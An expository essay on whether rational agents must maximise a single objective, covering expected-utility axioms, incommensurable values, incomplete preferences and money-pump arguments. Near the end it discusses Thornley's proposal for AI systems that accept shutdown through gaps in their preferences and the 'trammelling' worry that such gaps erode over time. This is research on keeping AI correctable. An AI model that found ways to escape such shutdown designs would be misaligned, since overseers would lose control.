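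Other researchers have replied that a single reward is not enough when an agent has several goals. A driverless taxi, for example, has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. According to Bowling and colleagues, Miura showed in 2022 that multidimensional rewards can express strictly more than a single reward can, and Pitis and co-authors proved that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to one objective. Csaba Szepesvári made a related point about agents that maximise one reward subject to limits on others. Bowling and colleagues answer that these goals violate at least one of the five axioms. Someone who finds such goals reasonable can take that as a reason to reject an axiom.

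An agent can satisfy independence and still violate another axiom needed to represent its choices with a single reward. Suppose an agent has two goals, and each step of delay reduces the value it places on the first by 10% and on the second by 50%. It maximises the expected sum of the two values, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It prefers 1.5 units of the second goal now to 1 unit of the first now. If both arrive one step later, its preference reverses, because the second is then worth 0.75 and the first 0.9. No single reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce these preferences, whatever discount factors are used with it. Such a reward does exist if the state also includes the time.

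## What follows for a rational agent if only one objective can be maximised

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern criticise the idea that society should aim at the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number. They argue that a principle of maximising two functions at once, taken literally, contradicts itself, because one function will generally not have its maximum where the other does. They consider it no better than telling a firm to earn the most revenue at the least outlay, and say that anyone who means an order of importance or a weighted average should state it.

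Von Neumann and Morgenstern consider people with different aims, each of whom controls only some of the actions that determine the result. They conclude that such a person does not face an ordinary maximum problem, and they developed the theory of games to handle this case. A solitary Robinson Crusoe does face an ordinary maximum problem, but only because they have already assumed that his satisfaction is a number. They do not argue that someone who cares about several things must have a function that combines them.

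The economist Michael Jensen applies the point to companies in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He argues that purposeful behaviour needs a single-valued objective, since a manager who has to maximise several things at once has no way to choose between them. But he allows the objective to be any function of those things, not just a weighted sum.

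### What each further conclusion requires

If one option has expected scores of 8 and 2 on two goals and another has 5 and 5, no choice gives the agent the most of both. The agent has to choose somehow, but logic does not determine how. It could rule out any option that is worse than another on both goals and then toss a coin between the rest, without contradicting itself. We need further premises to conclude anything more about the agent.

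| Conclusion | Further premise | An agent that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| One function ranks all the agent's options | Its preferences are complete and transitive and, for very large sets of options, meet a condition such as continuity | Mira, who cannot rank some trades of marbles for matchsticks |
| That function is an expected utility | Independence, and continuity in probabilities | An agent that maximises the product of its expected scores |
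| The expected utility is a weighted sum of the agent's values | If two options differ only in the expected amount of one value, the agent prefers the larger amount | An agent that maximises the expected product of its scores |

The premise in the last row implies that the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that offer the same expected amount of every value. Its expected utility must then be a weighted sum of those expected amounts, for the same reason as in Harsanyi's theorem.

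Jensen's requirement is only that an agent maximise a single objective. An agent can meet it without trading its goals at a fixed rate, for example by maximising the product of its scores on each goal.

### A constant price between values

According to Nisan's *A fungibility theorem*, an agent with fixed weights should trade one value for another at a rate set by the ratio of their weights. If a unit of the first value has three times the weight of a unit of the second, the agent gives up a unit of the first for anything more than three units of the second, even if it has almost none of the first left. This rate applies to values rather than goods, so a person's tenth sandwich may add less to her welfare than her first, but a unit of welfare always trades at the same rate.

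Nisan adds that there is a good reason not to split charitable donations. Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give. Each dollar produces 0.02 units of a value she weights at 3 if it goes to charity A, or 0.05 units of a value she weights at 1 if it goes to charity B. A dollar is then worth 0.06 at A and 0.05 at B. Every dollar she moves from B to A adds 0.01, so she should give everything to A. Splitting is equally good only if a dollar is worth the same at both.

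The conclusion can fail if returns diminish. Suppose a dollar to A is worth 0.06 at first, and this falls by 0.00002 with each dollar she gives. After $500 it has dropped to 0.05, the value of a dollar to B, so the other $500 should go to B even though her weights have not changed. If A is a large organisation and the value of a dollar there falls a hundred times more slowly, she would have to give $50,000 before switching, so she should still give her whole $1,000 to A.

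Aversion to risk can also justify splitting. Suppose each charity has an independent 50% chance of succeeding. A charity that succeeds produces 100 units of the same good from $1,000, or 50 from $500. Giving $1,000 to one charity and giving $500 to each of two both produce 50 units on average. But if the donor's utility is the square root of the good she does, giving everything to one charity has an expected utility of 5, while splitting has about 6.04.

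This argument depends on counting only her own donation. Suppose she cares about the square root of all such good in the world, and other donors have already produced a million units. Her utility is almost a straight line over the small range she can affect, so she has hardly any reason to split her donation. If one charity were even 1% more effective, she should give it everything.

An agent that maximises the product of the two values it produces also splits its money between the charities. If it gives s dollars to A, the product is 0.02s × 0.05(1,000 − s), which is highest when s is 500. The agent gives half to each charity however effective they are. Doubling A's effectiveness doubles the product for every split, so the best split stays the same, and the weight the agent implicitly places on A's value falls by half. This rule may suit someone who wants every cause to receive something,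 but anyone who wants donations to follow effectiveness has a reason to reject it.

Adopting fixed weights may require a person to override some of her present preferences. Nisan's example is someone who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. Any utility function conflicts with at least one of these preferences. Nisan still argues for adopting one, because if the person's present policy is not the best for any weighted sum, some weighted sum would give her more of what she values. This argument assumes that she can measure each of her values.

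### Values without a common measure

Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that an agent may have utilities that cannot be measured on a single scale unless one of them loses its essential nature. His example is someone who wants both income and love. If no action brings the most of both, there may be no best action.

Edmonds argues that the person's choice doesn't show she reduced income and love to one utility, because other mechanisms can also lead to a choice. We could define her utility function by what she chose, but then we can't use it to explain that choice. The function becomes useful only if it predicts what she does in another situation, and the weights that fit one choice often don't predict others.

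Edmonds also denies that money provides a common measure for all motives. Firms sometimes exchange research intelligence instead of selling it. Marriage can have large financial consequences, but he doubts we can explain it as two people each maximising a single utility.

Edmonds also uses the example of chess. Early in a game, players cannot work out which moves will win, so they rely on indicators such as the number of pieces, control of the central squares and the time left on the clock. The trade-offs between these indicators vary with the position and the opponent. Edmonds infers that the trade-offs result from the player's decision process and do not motivate it.

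The chess example supports incommensurable values less well than income and love do. A chess player has one final goal, and the single objective of maximising the probability of winning can make a knight worth more in one position than in another. But a player who cannot calculate that probability may still have to act on several indicators. Similarly, Edmonds argues that firms struggling to survive may watch profit, customer loyalty and the range of their products. He concludes that only evidence about behaviour could show that agents act as if they had one utility, and he considers the existing evidence ambiguous.

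*Multiple Objectives* (2001), a Rutgers University dissertation, takes the opposite side. It argues that claims of incommensurability rest on an untenable account of objectives, and that people use experience to set priorities among their goals. This may explain how a person comes to have a trade-off between income and love, but it doesn't show that a person without one is irrational.

Values might also be incomparable regardless of what people prefer. Lederman cites philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, who think that trade-offs between goods such as achievement and happiness can leave two lives unranked, so that neither is better and they are not equally good.

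Lederman argues that if some lives are unranked in this way, rationality probably doesn't require complete preferences. Suppose Mira knows that trading two matchsticks for four marbles would make her neither better off, nor worse off, nor exactly as well off as before. If nothing else is at stake, it is hard to see why she should form a preference. She could say that neither option is better and that her preferences match the facts.

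Lederman's puzzle about the coin flip between two trades counts against incomplete preferences, since it doesn't arise for complete ones. He considers it weak evidence, because gambles may be harder to rank than their prizes. We can easily rank bundles of dollar bills, and people's disagreement about how much a casino gamble is worth gives us no reason to doubt that ranking.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

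Lederman shows that Mira can still consistently value a gamble at its average prize whenever she can rank all its prizes, without having to prefer the coin flip between her two hard trades. For example, if she would either win four marbles and four matchsticks or lose two of each on a coin flip, the flip is worth one of each to her. She has to give up independence, but she can keep stochastic dominance, the principle that she should prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of better prizes.

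An example from the philosopher Caspar Hare shows that even this principle is controversial when preferences are incomplete. Suppose Mira likes bundles A and B but cannot rank them, and adding a matchstick and a marble to either one does not help her rank them.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| L | A | B |
| L+ | B, plus one of each | A, plus one of each |

However the coin lands, she has no preference between the results of L and L+, which suggests that she may choose either gamble. Yet L+ offers an improved A and an improved B with the same chances that L offers A and B. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must therefore prefer L+. If they are right, rationality can require an agent to prefer one gamble to another even when it knows that it will have no preference between their results.

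When an agent cannot rank some of its options, the most permissive rule for choosing excludes only those it likes less than another available option. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposes a stricter rule called Strong Maximality. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, is indifferent between b and c, and cannot rank a against c. The permissive rule allows a or c. Strong Maximality removes b because a is better, then removes c because it is as good as b, which leaves only a.

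Bradley requires rational preferences only to be Suzumura consistent, not complete or even transitive. Suzumura consistency forbids a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. Such preferences can always be extended to a complete and transitive ranking, so the agent could rank the options it has not yet compared without giving up any existing preference, but it would need a reason to do so.

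### A money pump for incomplete preferences

One possible reason to avoid gaps in preferences is that they can cost the agent money. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) describes a money pump that Chang suggested in 1997. Suppose a woman has a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and cannot rank her wedding album against the egg, with or without the dollar. A trader offers her the album for the egg and the dollar, then offers to return the egg, but not the dollar, in exchange for the album. She has no preference against either trade, so she may accept both and end up a dollar poorer.

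Her preferences don't force her to accept either trade. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. After the first trade, she has turned down the egg and the dollar. She likes the egg alone less, so she refuses the second trade and keeps the album.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences. The argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict her later choices. Suppose the policy ruled out the album because she had turned down something better, and the only other option was worse than the album. Then that option would also be worse than what she had turned down. She would have foreseen that the first trade could only leave her with something worse, so she wouldn't have made it.

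Unlike the resolute mean-variance agent, she can keep to her plan without passing up something she would otherwise prefer, because she has no preference between the album and the egg alone.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that only the options still available should guide a choice. Once she has the album, she can no longer keep both the egg and the dollar, so what she gave up is a sunk cost. On his view, she may then rationally choose the egg alone. Her mistake is making the first trade, because it could leave her with something worse than she had and could not lead to anything she would prefer.

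He then builds a longer money pump for an agent who takes this precaution. Suppose she starts with the egg and $2, and a difference of a dollar or two never lets her rank the egg against the album. The trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg and $1 | egg alone, or album and $1 | accept |
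| 2 | egg alone | album and $1 | either |
| 3 | album and $1 | egg and $2, or album alone | accept |
| 4 | album alone | egg and $2 | either |

She works backwards from the fourth offer, where she might choose either option. If she refused the third offer, she could therefore end up with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1. Refusing also couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album and $1, so she would accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, she would then be choosing between the egg alone and the album with $1, which she cannot rank. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg alone, so she accepts it and keeps the egg and $1. If she had refused every offer, she would still have $2.

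Thornley's policy also blocks this money pump. After turning down the album and $1, she won't take the album alone, and after turning down the egg and $1, she won't take the egg alone. If she refuses the first offer, she can then end up only with the egg and $2, which is better than the egg and $1, or with the album and $1, which is not worse. So she doesn't need to pay for safety.

The two philosophers disagree about whether an agent may take into account the options it gave up. The same question divided defenders and critics of independence, but an agent with gaps in its preferences sacrifices less by taking those options into account. The woman who will never swap the album for the egg alone refuses only because she once gave up the egg and a dollar. If she had been offered just the album and the egg alone from the start, she might have picked either, so her refusal doesn't show that she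 now simply prefers the album.

Gustafsson assumes that whether an agent is rational cannot be a matter of luck. On this assumption, preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. His argument therefore does not depend on how likely anyone is to meet such a trader. He also takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options when comparing them, so the agent need not have compared every pair in advance, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

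The outcome affects the other axioms too. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume complete preferences, so they do not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Thornley also criticises writers on AI safety who claim theorems show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not address such strategies, and money-pump arguments depend on premises that an agent can reject.

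The proof in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) does not settle the dispute either. It assumes that an agent considers only the lotteries available to it, but an agent that follows Thornley's policy also considers what it has turned down.

### Whether the agent ends up with one objective anyway

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. Their example is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but cannot rank anchovy against either.

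Suppose a coin flip determines whether she starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, or starts with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If she accepts only swaps she positively prefers, she refuses both and has an equal chance of ending up with mushroom or anchovy. If she accepts both, she has an equal chance of anchovy or pepperoni, which is better because the chance of anchovy is the same and pepperoni replaces mushroom.

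She can avoid this loss by comparing whole plans before the coin lands. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a rule for this, based on Bradley's. The agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was previously worse than another it now finds acceptable. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule, knows the structure of its choices and reasons backwards from the last one never pursues a plan that it ranks below another available one. An agent that only looks ahead, without predicting its later choices, also avoids such plans if the probability of each event does not depend on what it plans to do afterwards.

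But a person who accepts both swaps acts just like someone who ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Petersen uses "trammelling" to name the general worry that, after enough choices, an agent with gaps in its preferences might behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences. This matters for Thornley's proposal to design AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button, because the proposal relies on gaps in the systems' preferences.

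Petersen replies that an agent can make a choice without having had to make it. Suppose a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it picks one arbitrarily and starts walking. We can soon predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the other. Petersen also considers agents that encounter options they had not thought of. In cases without chance events, the number of options that the agent cannot rank against each other limits how far its preferences can come to look complete. If no new options appear, its preferences do not become more complete at all.

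A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that Petersen's rule only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. This fairly describes the agent's later behaviour. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, an observer can explain every step with a utility function that ranks hay above water. But the observer could not have known this function before the mule picked a direction, and might have needed the opposite ranking to explain another mule with the same preferences.
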